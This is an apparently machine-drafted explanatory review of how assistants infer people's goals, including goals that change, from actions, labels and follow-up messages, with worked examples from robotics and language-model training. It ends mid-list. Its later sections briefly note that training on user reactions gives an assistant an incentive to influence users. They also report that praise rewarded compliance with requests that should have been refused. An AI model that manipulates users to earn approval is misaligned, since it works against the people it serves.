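# Inferring a collaborator's changing goals from behaviour

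## Goals, behaviour and the assistant's problem

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Robots that share a kitchen or a building site with people need it, as do software assistants that edit documents or write code, because people rarely spell out everything they want. People also change their minds, but most research on goal inference assumes that they want the same thing from start to finish. Inference is harder when someone switches to a new goal partway through without saying so.

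Suppose a person is making a berry smoothie with a robot's help. The berries are out, the blender is on, and the robot has fetched yogurt and a glass. The person then decides to make a fruit parfait instead (yogurt, fruit and oats in a glass) but doesn't say so. Next, they pour the yogurt into the glass rather than the blender. Both dishes use berries, yogurt and a glass, so the pour is the first visible sign that the goal has changed. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) staged this scene with a real robot and one of the researchers playing the cook.

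A robot that misses the pour keeps helping with a smoothie nobody wants, but one that reacts to every odd movement will eventually abandon a smoothie the person still wants. *MindZero* (2026), a paper on assistants that infer goals while they watch, treats this as a problem of timing, because the assistant has to settle on a goal early enough to be useful, but help towards the wrong goal can take a lot of effort to reverse. Two quantities describe this tension: detection delay, which is the time between a goal change and the assistant's recognition of it, and false alarms, which are reported goal changes when the goal has not changed.

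### Goals, rewards, policies and beliefs

A goal is the outcome a person is currently trying to bring about, such as a parfait on the counter. A goal change occurs when the person replaces one goal with another during a collaboration. The goal set is the list or space of goals the assistant considers possible. In the kitchen setting used by Ghose and colleagues, it contains 30 recipes.

A reward function puts a number on what happens, so that better courses of events score higher. Any goal yields one. Charge a small cost for every step until the parfait is ready, and the highest-scoring behaviour is the quickest route to a parfait. Reward functions can also express trade-offs that a bare goal leaves out, for instance how much mess a person will accept to save a minute. (A reward model is a reward function that a system has learned, usually from annotators' comparisons of outputs.)

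A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in each situation. Different policies can achieve the same goal, since the fruit can go in before or after the yogurt.

The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over the goal set. Before the pour, it might assign 0.9 to the smoothie, 0.05 to the parfait and the rest to other recipes. "Belief about the world" refers instead to a person's belief about something like whether the blender works or the milk has gone off.

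### Noisily rational choice

To get from actions to goals, an assistant needs some assumption about how people with a given goal behave. Perfect efficiency is too strict, because people dither and reach for the wrong jar. The usual assumption is noisily rational choice: people usually, but not always, pick the action that best serves their goal. As a formula:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

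The value of an action includes the step and everything that can follow from it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one.

An invented example shows what β does. A person who wants a parfait is holding the yogurt. If they pour it into the glass, four steps remain. If they pour it into the blender, six remain, because they will have to fetch more yogurt. If each step subtracts 1, the values of the two actions are −4 and −6. With β at 0, the person is equally likely to do either. They choose the glass 55 percent of the time with β at 0.1, 88 percent with β at 1, and 99.8 percent with β at 3. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) give the two limits in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. As β falls to zero, the person picks at random among all actions, and as it grows without bound, they pick only among the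 best ones, at random if several tie.

So β also sets how much the assistant can learn from one action. Suppose the costs are reversed, so that the glass is now the worse choice for someone who still wants a smoothie. With β at 3, that person would pour into the glass about once in 400 times, so seeing the pour is close to proof that they no longer want a smoothie. With β at 0.1, they would do it 45 percent of the time, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it. Because β multiplies value, it is meaningful only relative to the scale of the values. If every cost doubles, half the β describes the same person.

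Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form for a person who settles for "good enough", meaning that their choices fall on average within some margin of the best. Of all the distributions that fit this description, the exponential one has maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond the description itself. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. They also point to the form's wide use in psychology, economics and AI. These are decent reasons to start from the formula, but they aren't evidence that a tired cook's mistakes become exponentially rarer as they become more serious.

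### The assistance game

The formula describes only the person. An assistance game is a model that adds an assistant, which shares the person's reward but doesn't know what it is. At the start, the state of the world and a hidden parameter encoding what the person wants are drawn at random. The person sees the parameter, while the assistant knows only how likely each value was. Both then act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on the parameter.

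*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes sharing a person's reward from copying it. If a robot watched someone who drinks coffee in the morning and adopted that person's reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In the paper's cooperative game, the robot is instead rewarded when the person gets coffee.

An older, related model is the hidden-goal Markov decision process, which Fern and Tadepalli introduced in 2010 in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. A Markov decision process describes a world in which actions lead from state to state with known probabilities, and each step brings a reward or a penalty. In the hidden-goal version, the assistant sees the whole world and everything the person does, but does not know the person's goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed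 the idea in full in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Finding the best assistance is very hard in general (PSPACE-complete, even when no action has a random outcome), so they used shortcuts, which did well. When twelve graduate students cooked from eight recipes in a simulated kitchen, the better of two decision rules cut the number of actions they had to take by 64 percent.

Fern and colleagues model the person as part of the environment, following a given policy regardless of what the assistant is learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person as a player in a game with the robot. The person then has a reason to teach, because a slower action can be worthwhile if it leaves the robot better informed. They prove that people cannot, in general, do best by acting as though the robot were absent. They also prove that the robot can act optimally using only the current state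 of the world and its belief, without the rest of the history. Later work, such as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), treats both models as the origin of the assistance game.

Neither model allows for the cook who switches to a parfait. In the hidden-goal process the goal "remains constant throughout an episode", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the reward parameters as static. In their closing pages, Fern and colleagues say that practical systems would have to handle users who forget their goals or change their intentions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) still assumes that people do not switch goals mid-task, although several of the same researchers had dropped that assumption a year earlier.

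The mathematics allows a person's goal to change. *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, uses a separate transition function for the goal, which gives the probability of each next goal based on the current goal, the state of the world and the helper's latest action. In such a model, a person making a smoothie can switch to making a parfait, and the helper's behaviour can contribute to the switch.

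### Five changes that look alike

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically on the way to her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be off to her next errand. A model that allows only one fixed goal can explain the turn only as noise, which means a low β. The cook's pour is ambiguous in the same way. It could be a slip, or any of at least five things could have changed.

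| What has changed | What the yogurt in the glass would mean | Useful help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The goal: the outcome the person wants now | They want a parfait instead of a smoothie | Fetch the oats |
| A subgoal: a stage on the way to the outcome | The fruit is ready, and they have moved on to measuring yogurt for the blender | Load the fruit into the blender |
| The plan: the route to the outcome | They will mix the smoothie in the glass with a hand blender | Fetch the hand blender |
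| A belief about the world: what the person takes to be true | They have just noticed a crack in the blender jug and need somewhere to put the yogurt | Find another jug |
| A lasting preference: what the person likes from day to day | They have gone off smoothies for good | Help with the parfait, and stop suggesting smoothies |

The next action often shows which explanation is right. If the yogurt goes from the glass into the blender, the person was measuring. But a change in one category can also cause a change in another. A person who finds that the jug is cracked may make a new plan or give up on smoothies. If they give up, a belief about the world and the goal have both changed within seconds.

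Whether a change in behaviour counts as a new goal or a new plan depends on which goals the designers list. Switching from a smoothie to a parfait is a change of goal if the goals are recipes, but a change of plan if they are "breakfast" and "lunch". In their 2026 paper, Ghose and colleagues allow for different plans by giving each goal a bank of policies, such as several valid orders for adding an omelette's ingredients. To calculate how likely an action is under a goal, the robot averages over all the policies in that goal's bank. It can therefore treat an unusual order of steps as another way to make an omelette if the bank contains that order, but otherwise it may mistake the new plan for a new goal.

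Accounting for a person's false beliefs requires a different change to the model. The models that Baker and colleagues tested assume that the person sees everything relevant, so the person's beliefs always match the truth. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) drops this assumption. In its version of noisily rational choice, an action depends on the person's goal and on the state they think they are in, and the observer infers both together. This makes actions more ambiguous, because the same pour now fits many combinations of goal and belief. The person might want a parfait and think the jug is sound, or want a smoothie and think it is cracked.

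Baker and colleagues distinguish general preferences, which hold across situations, from the goals people form in each situation. Making a parfait is good evidence of what someone wants for breakfast today, but weak evidence of what they will want next month. An assistant that stores "dislikes smoothies" after a single pour makes an error that can affect later meals.

### Implicit cues

The cook poured the yogurt to make a parfait, and the robot happened to learn from it. The pour was an implicit cue, which is something a person does or says for another purpose that also carries information about their goal. An explicit annotation, by contrast, is a label, rating or comparison that someone gives in order to tell a system what is wanted. Jeon and colleagues say that people "leak" implicit information. For example, a robot can infer from shoes lined up by the door that somebody cares about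 order there, even if it never saw anyone line them up. *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026) describes a system based on such traces. Its robot compares the workspace before and after a person moves something and uses the difference to choose its next action, without being asked.

According to Jeon and colleagues, such cues are informative because of what the person could have done instead. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, and the cook could have used the blender. In an explicit comparison the system displays the options, but with an implicit cue the assistant has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference. If the blender was out of the cook's reach, the pour into the glass is much weaker evidence about dessert-like breakfasts than it seems.

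Speech can also be an implicit cue, because whether a cue is implicit depends on its purpose. A cook who asks "Do we have any oats?" wants to know what is in the cupboard, but if the smoothie recipe has no oats, the question is also evidence that the cook is making the parfait. Even an instruction is often explicit about an action and only implicit about the goal behind it. The method in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) relies on this. It uses a language model to estimate how probable an utterance would be under each possible goal, so a request for the red key raises the probability of every goal that needs that key (NUS Computing, *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners*, 2025). Similarly, in the staged kitchen scene, the cook named each action aloud so that the software could register it, but the robot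 still had to infer the dish.

Even when a person states their goal outright, the assistant still has to guess at the details. In an example from the 2026 paper by Ghose and colleagues, someone says they want oatmeal, but not whether to use milk or water, or which toppings to prepare. People who know that a robot is watching may also act partly for its benefit, as the assistance game gives them reason to do. For example, a cook making a parfait may hold the yogurt over the glass for a moment and look at the robot to communicate with it.

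## Annotators' labels and users' behaviour as training signals

A robot can infer a cook's goal from actions such as pouring yogurt into a glass, but most language assistants have learned what people want from explicit annotation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as a three-part system. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons, then train the assistant to score well on the reward model without straying too far from the model they began with. Labels and behaviour both carry information about what people want, but they go out of date in different ways.

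### From comparisons to a trained assistant

A reward model gives each answer to a request a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the two options have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to choose either. A gap of 1 in A's favour means that they choose A 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. This is noisily rational choice with two options and β set to 1. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

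Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss is 0.05 if the preferred answer scores 3 points higher than the other answer and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

The developers then train the assistant's policy to maximise

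average reward − τ × KL(new policy, reference policy)

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference policy is the assistant before this stage, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from it. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that relation to train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

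Both routes assume that r stays the same while the data is being collected. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) points out that if r changes, the outdated preferences look like label noise.

### What 60 old labels do to 40 new ones

Suppose annotators compare the same two answers 100 times. They choose A in the first 60 comparisons, then their preferences change and they choose B in the other 40. The reward model's loss on all 100 labels is lowest when its predicted probability of choosing A, σ(gap), equals A's overall share of 0.6. The gap between the two rewards is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41 in A's favour, so the model still ranks A first even though the annotators now all prefer B.

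Policy training then makes the error bigger. Son and colleagues set τ to 0.1 in their experiments with language models. At that value, an assistant that gave A and B equally often before training will give A about 58 times as often as B, or 98 percent of the time. A larger τ narrows the gap but doesn't put B ahead. At τ = 1, the assistant still gives A 60 percent of the time. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes more generally that the KL penalty limits how far a policy drifts but does not correct a stale reward.

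We can't tell what went wrong from the counts alone, because a stable population in which 60 percent of people like A would produce the same 60 and 40, and so would one indecisive annotator. A reward model can handle a new goal if the request states it, because it scores each answer relative to a request, and "a smoothie recipe" and "a parfait recipe" are different requests. Problems arise when the person's goal changes but the request stays the same.

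People sometimes change their answers to identical questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the 60 comparisons in every session were repeats. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on the choices of the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16 percent higher than models of the most stable ones, and the errors grew over time for the least stable group.

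Some of this was probably real change. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, as though they had settled on a simpler rule. Others' choices varied with no visible pattern, possibly because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, and that choices alone are a poor way to tell them apart.

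### Letting old labels fade

Son and colleagues proposed an early fix for preference training. They multiply each comparison's loss by γ raised to the power of its age, with γ a little below 1, so the newest label counts fully and older ones count progressively less. In the example above, with one label per time step and γ at 0.95, the 40 recent labels carry a total weight of 17.4 and the 60 old ones only 2.5. The gap becomes −1.96, which puts B well ahead. B takes the lead at its 14th label, compared with its 61st without weighting. A smaller γ would shorten this detection delay but would also make the model react to every run of odd answers.

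They tested the method, NS-DPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using two existing reward models to simulate people's preferences before and after a change. When the change came late, leaving few new labels, NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percent in accuracy at predicting current preferences. It did no worse than ordinary DPO when preferences hadn't changed. Writing the time step into the prompt barely helped. But for one of the three datasets, they calculated γ from the known date of the change, which a deployed assistant wouldn't have.

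Later work has brought the idea closer to a single user. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies time decay to the turns of one long dialogue because the user's intent can shift partway through. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a model that infers the current reward from a few recent preference examples in its context, without retraining. The paper proves that adding response times to the choices makes it possible to recover the reward for preferences that are new to the model.

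A uniform discount also throws away labels that are still good. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses selective forgetting instead. Its system chooses among answers from 21 language models, using a small network that predicts how a given user will rate each one. It also keeps an uncertainty estimate for each feature of the answers and the user. When a prediction's error exceeds that user's running average, the system raises the uncertainty for the features involved and leaves the other estimates unchanged.

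PEARL was tested on ratings from 1,500 real users, with artificially imposed changes in preference. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. A model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than picking answers at random (0.537). By the paper's analysis, the error tracker responds within one interaction of a shift. However, it is very sensitive, and the system adds uncertainty back in about 40 percent of interactions. That does little harm when the only consequence is a little more exploration, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to abandon a collaborator's current goal.

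### Labels, corrections and off-switches as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan's framework, reward-rational implicit choice, puts annotation and behaviour into one formula. Jeon and colleagues treat anything a person does as picking an option c from a set of options C. A grounding function, ψ, then translates each option into something the robot can do, because a reward function can score a robot's movements but not a shove or a sentence. The formula for noisily rational choice then becomes

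P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C

The types of feedback differ in what fills C and ψ.

| What the person does | The options they chose from | What the choice stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks one of two behaviours on display | Those two behaviours | The behaviour they picked |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way they could have moved | The movement they made |
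| Pushes the robot's arm mid-task | Every push they could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off, or doing nothing | What the robot had done so far, followed by standing still |

The first row is the Bradley–Terry formula with an extra parameter, β. The last row shows how much the robot can learn from a single button press. It compares what it was about to do with stopping immediately, and concludes that the person thought stopping was better.

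Jeon and colleagues explain that when nobody has to write down the option set, a person can search for a good demonstration among all the possible ones, even though a designer couldn't list them. But the assistant then has to guess what is in the set.

How much we can infer from a user's silence depends heavily on that guess. Suppose an assistant rewords a paragraph and the user leaves the new wording alone. Assume that the effort of correcting it has a disutility of 1, fixing a bad wording has a benefit of 3, and β is 1 (these numbers are invented). A user who reads the paragraph will leave a good wording alone 73 percent of the time and a bad one 12 percent of the time, so silence is about six times as likely if the wording is good. If only half of users read it, those figures become 87 and 56 percent, and silence is only about one and a half times as likely if the wording is good, because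 the silence of users who never read the paragraph is no evidence of its quality.

When nobody asked the person a question, the designer has to assume which options the person had, which of them they noticed, and what each one would have meant for the assistant. The formula also assumes that r is the same for every choice. If a cook spent ten actions making a smoothie and the next five making a parfait, fitting one reward to all fifteen would repeat the mistake with the 60 and 40 labels. Behaviour is available sooner than annotations, but it becomes outdated in the same way if the model doesn't allow for a goal change.

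### Training on the user's next message

Users of language assistants produce a great deal of behavioural data in their follow-up messages, where they complain, ask for revisions, report that the code crashed or move on to something else. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages directly, without annotators or a reward model. They start from the premise that a language model can often identify what was wrong with an answer after reading the user's reply.

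Each training example consists of the conversation so far (x), the assistant's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). The method runs the same model twice over the same answer. The first run uses the conversation alone, as usual. The second adds the follow-up to the prompt, with a note that it is a future user message that should guide the answer. This second version is the hindsight policy. Neither run writes a new answer. They only give the probability of each token, or word fragment, of the old one. The training signal for token i is the log-ratio

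ln P(token i | x, o, earlier tokens) − ln P(token i | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes a token more likely if its log-ratio is positive and less likely if it is negative. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. If the complaint cuts the probability of the token after "YES" from 0.2 to 0.02 (invented figures), that token's log-ratio is ln(0.1), or −2.3, and training makes the assistant less likely to continue after "YES". On average, training moves the ordinary policy towards the hindsight policy, so the model is in effect its own teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users, the training also raises the user's unseen reward.

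They trained four models on about 50,000 examples drawn from 14,000 real conversations. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a subset of the large public log WildChat that favours exchanges in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. Qwen3-8B improved on every main benchmark. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its creative writing score rose from 13.7 to 16.2. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained at most 1.8 points on any benchmark.

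The smaller Qwen3-4B had the largest gain and the only sizeable decline. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard prompts, mostly mathematics and coding, fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models interpret follow-ups less reliably. The choice of conversations also affected the results. On a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval gain shrank to 1.4 points and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

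Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which older GPT models had written, halved its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from copying those answers.

They also tested a change of preference. A simulated user preferred one style, such as concise and casual answers, for 250 interactions and then wanted the opposite. The model soon reversed what it had learned. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the user was another language model whose job was to react to the answers, and because the change concerned writing style rather than goals.

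### Follow-ups that announce a new goal

The method treats the user's next message as evidence about the model's last answer, but people often send that message because the answer was fine and they now want something else. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this case with follow-ups unrelated to the answer. In one example, the model drafted a friendly email about a project and the user then asked for 27 × 4. The log-ratios stayed close to zero across the email, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the exchange. Some were weakly positive, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about, which means that a change of topic can act as weak positive feedback.

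That is the right behaviour for an unrelated question, but the check is small. The paper displays 24 examples, including the relevant follow-ups it uses for contrast. An arithmetic question is also the easiest kind of new goal to recognise. A user might ask for a breakfast recipe, get a good one for a smoothie, and then write "Actually, make it something I can eat with a spoon." Given that message, the word "blend" becomes much less probable, so training would push the model away from smoothies when people ask for breakfast, even though the smoothie was a good answer to the original request.

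One of the paper's successful examples has the same ambiguity. A user asks the model to rewrite its draft email in a formal, professional tone, and the log-ratios for words like "Hey" and "Quick" turn strongly negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the model will write more formally when this user needs help with work emails. That is the right change if the user disliked the casual tone. But if they had just decided to send the same news to a client, the first draft suited its original purpose, and the model has mistaken a temporary goal for a lasting preference.

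*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a system that tries to separate these cases before training. It splits a follow-up into parts and compares each part with the original request. A part is a fix if every valid answer to that request would have to satisfy it, as with a factual correction. It is a refinement if it favours some valid answers over others, as with a wish for a kitchen analogy. It is null if it is ambiguous, conflicting, irrelevant or a separate request. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, refinements train a second component that decides case by case whether to adjust an answer, and null parts affect neither. "Something I can eat with a spoon" would probably count as a refinement, so the model wouldn't learn to avoid suggesting smoothies in general.

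In logs of real conversations, about 38 percent of the parts were null, compared with 26 percent in a set with simulated users. Li and colleagues also found that 97.0 percent of simulated users' first replies to an answer were relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 50.4 percent of real users' first replies. This gap is a reason to discount any result that rests on simulated users alone.

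The researchers compared SLIFT with Kleine Buening and colleagues' approach of training on whole messages. On a benchmark of learning from simulated feedback, whole-message training moved Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model from 49.8 to 48.7. SLIFT raised the scores to 55.9 and 53.2. When the researchers used the same update for fixes and refinements, the Ministral model scored about two points lower than it had with SLIFT.

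Shopping assistants need a similar filter. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort customers' replies into five types, four of which contain usable criticism or preferences. They discard the fifth type, a change of topic or an abandoned search, because it reveals little about the quality of the recommendation. That is sensible for their purpose, but an assistant that tracks goals needs the discarded messages, because a customer who drops the search for a tent and asks about hotels has shown that their goal has changed.

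Averaging can also keep short-lived goals out of the training signal. In *UPSHIFT*, Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) record a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it writes) for its first answer and for its answer after feedback. They take the difference between the two in each conversation, average the differences over all of one user's conversations, and add the result to the model's activations when that user asks something new. If a user repeatedly asks for missing steps in a proof, the resulting shift remains in the average, while a one-off switch from an email to a poem mostly cancels out.

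They tried this on 40 simulated users, each with 60 past conversations, and had another language model play the user and judge answers on new topics. The best setting raised Qwen3-8B's Elo rating (a scale borrowed from chess) from 1364 to 1605, which corresponds to winning about four in five comparisons. Shifts taken from other users scored 32 to 105 points lower than the user's own. Reversing the direction of the user's own shift scored lower still, so the effect depends on what the user had asked for.

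UPSHIFT therefore helps with lasting preferences by discarding most of the information that would reveal a goal change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that goals may change during a conversation and that later feedback may add a requirement rather than refine an old preference. If nothing recurs across a user's conversations, the average may mix conflicting requests or reflect how a task usually progresses.

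### Thanks for a failed attempt

Even when a follow-up does concern the last answer, it can be a misleading training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user turn in 109 conversations and found that feedback became more common as conversations went on. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards. Most feedback was negative. When Liu and colleagues examined the rare praise by hand, they found users congratulating a model for complying with requests it should have refused, so a system that learns from all praise would learn from those cases too.

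The feedback was common but hard to find automatically. A language model with a detailed prompt found only 36 percent of the feedback turns in complete conversations, and 39 percent of the turns it flagged contained no feedback.

Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model rewrite unsatisfactory answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch, and trained smaller models on the results. Training on rewrites that used complaints from WildChat raised the small model Vicuna-7B from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions that people wrote for testing. Rewrites from scratch raised it only to 6.38. On WildBench, where the questions are longer and more complex, the model's score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints and rose to 28.0 without them. One explanation they offer is that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which makes its answers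 worse when the request already contains everything the user wants. Qwen3-4B's decline on hard prompts would fit that explanation, although the two studies used different methods and neither tested it directly.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year, in which a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained overnight on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, the scores of models that learned from the true outcome rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Other models relied on a separate program that read the shopper's reaction.

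The second version of that program scored some failed attempts as successes because the shopper was polite. One shopper asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the program gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five models that relied on the program stopped buying anything at all after learning from one to three such farewells on the first night.

Kongsilp's third version used a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result. After two weeks, four of five models scored between 53 and 60, close to those trained on true outcomes. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10 percent of the attempts they learned from were failures. Clear verdicts were rare, so these models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the others. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline, since models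 in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks while learning from even fewer attempts.

In a customer-service test, the customers had no way of seeing whether the assistant had really changed their booking. They thanked it sincerely, the program read their thanks correctly, and 80 percent of the resulting lessons were failures. The larger of the two models fell from completing 23 percent of tasks to 4 percent. In the terms Jeon and colleagues use, these customers never had the option of complaining about the error, so their thanks carried no information about it. (Training on true outcomes also hurt here, with a fall from 23 to 13 percent, so bad lessons can't account for the whole loss.)

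Across 97 of the two-week shopping lives, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp warns that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only supply failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence because every model started at about the same level. Six of the seven reaction-trained models that learned from a failed attempt that night ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen finished under 28, and it had never learned from anything.

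Kongsilp suggests learning from actions instead, since a shopper can say goodbye politely and still buy nothing. Zhang and colleagues use purchases as one of their two signals, and find them reliable but rare and slow to arrive. A purchase at the end of a conversation also doesn't show which of the assistant's suggestions led to it. When the customer buys nothing, it's unclear whether the assistant failed or the customer stopped wanting the shoes.

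### Annotation and behaviour compared

Annotators' labels and users' behaviour each have advantages the other lacks. With labels, we know which options the annotator chose between, but a label usually records a snap judgement. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that annotators rate an answer on the spot, before anyone has acted on it and seen the result. Behaviour comes from the person the assistant is helping, at the moment of use, but training on people's reactions also gives the assistant an incentive to influence them.

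| | Explicit annotation | Users' behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Every label takes somebody's time. Keswani and colleagues paid participants 12 dollars an hour. | Users do no extra work, but developers must sort the results. About 38 percent of the parts in Li and colleagues' real follow-ups gave no usable direction. |
| Timing | Usually before release, and before anyone has acted on the answer | During the task, though outcomes such as purchases can come much later |
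| Ambiguity | The options are known, but the reasons are not, and people answer the same question differently on different days. | The designer has to guess the options, what the person noticed, and whether they were reacting to the assistant at all. |
| Whose wants | Those of the annotators, usually pooled | Those of the user, including harmful ones, and limited to what the user can see |
| Response to change | Old labels keep their full weight until developers discount or replace them. | The next action can reveal a new goal, but training on it may penalise an answer that suited the old one. |

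## Working out a fixed goal from a person's actions

An assistant can learn from a person's behaviour without retraining its model, by updating only its belief about what the person wants right now. The usual method is inverse planning, which works backwards from the observed actions to infer which goal would make them sensible. The simplest form assumes that the goal stays the same throughout.

### The calculation

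Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, set out the procedure in a few lines. List the possible goals and give each one a starting probability, known as the prior. When the person acts, work out how likely that action would be under each goal. Multiply each goal's probability by that likelihood, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to one again. The result serves as the prior for the next action. As a formula:

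new belief in goal ∝ P(action | goal) × old belief in goal

Here is the kitchen with only two dishes on the list. All the numbers are invented.

| Next action | If the person wants a smoothie | If the person wants a parfait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put something in the blender | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Put something in the glass | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Fetch berries | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 |

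Suppose the assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 in each dish and sees the person tip berries into the blender. The smoothie gets 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300 and the parfait gets 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Dividing by their sum gives a belief in the smoothie of 0.923. A second blender action raises it to 0.993. If the person had only fetched berries, both products would have been 0.150 and the belief would have stayed at 0.5.

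Only the ratio between the two columns matters. Each blender action multiplies the odds on a smoothie by 12, so even odds become 12 to 1 after the first and 144 to 1 after the second. Fetching berries has a ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way, however often people do it. The formula for noisily rational choice gives a ratio of 12 if the wrong container adds two steps and β is about 1.24.

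The prior matters too. If the person makes smoothies on nine mornings out of ten, a single glass action raises the probability of the parfait only to 0.57. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a blender action followed by a glass action returns the belief to where it started. This is correct if the goal is fixed, but not if the person may have switched goals between the two actions.

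An efficient action can be uninformative. Chandra and colleagues wanted to animate a robot helping another character reach its destination. When both characters simply took the best actions for their goals, the helper could end up with nothing to do, and inverse planning couldn't distinguish helpfulness from indifference. So they had a program choose the actions that most raised the probability an inverse planner assigned to the intended story. In one of their studies, viewers of these animations were nine times as likely to identify the relationship between two characters correctly. This suggests that people interpret behaviour in broadly the same way as an inverse planner.

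### When people plan only a few steps ahead

A real assistant has to compute the likelihoods in the table. If it models the person's choices as noisily rational, it needs the value of every available action for every goal, so it has to work out the best way to continue after each action. This quickly becomes impossible. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested their method on four problems, including one about attacks on computer servers that has around 10³⁰ possible states.

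The formula also treats every mistake as a slip in a single action, whereas people often carry out a bad plan perfectly. In another test problem, a character walks through a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. A character heading for the blue gem may use its key on the first door without noticing that there is another door behind it. Each step makes sense to someone who hasn't looked far ahead, even though the plan fails.

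Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore put the limits into the planning:

1. The person has a search budget, which is the number of situations they will consider before acting. It varies at random, and medium budgets are the most common.
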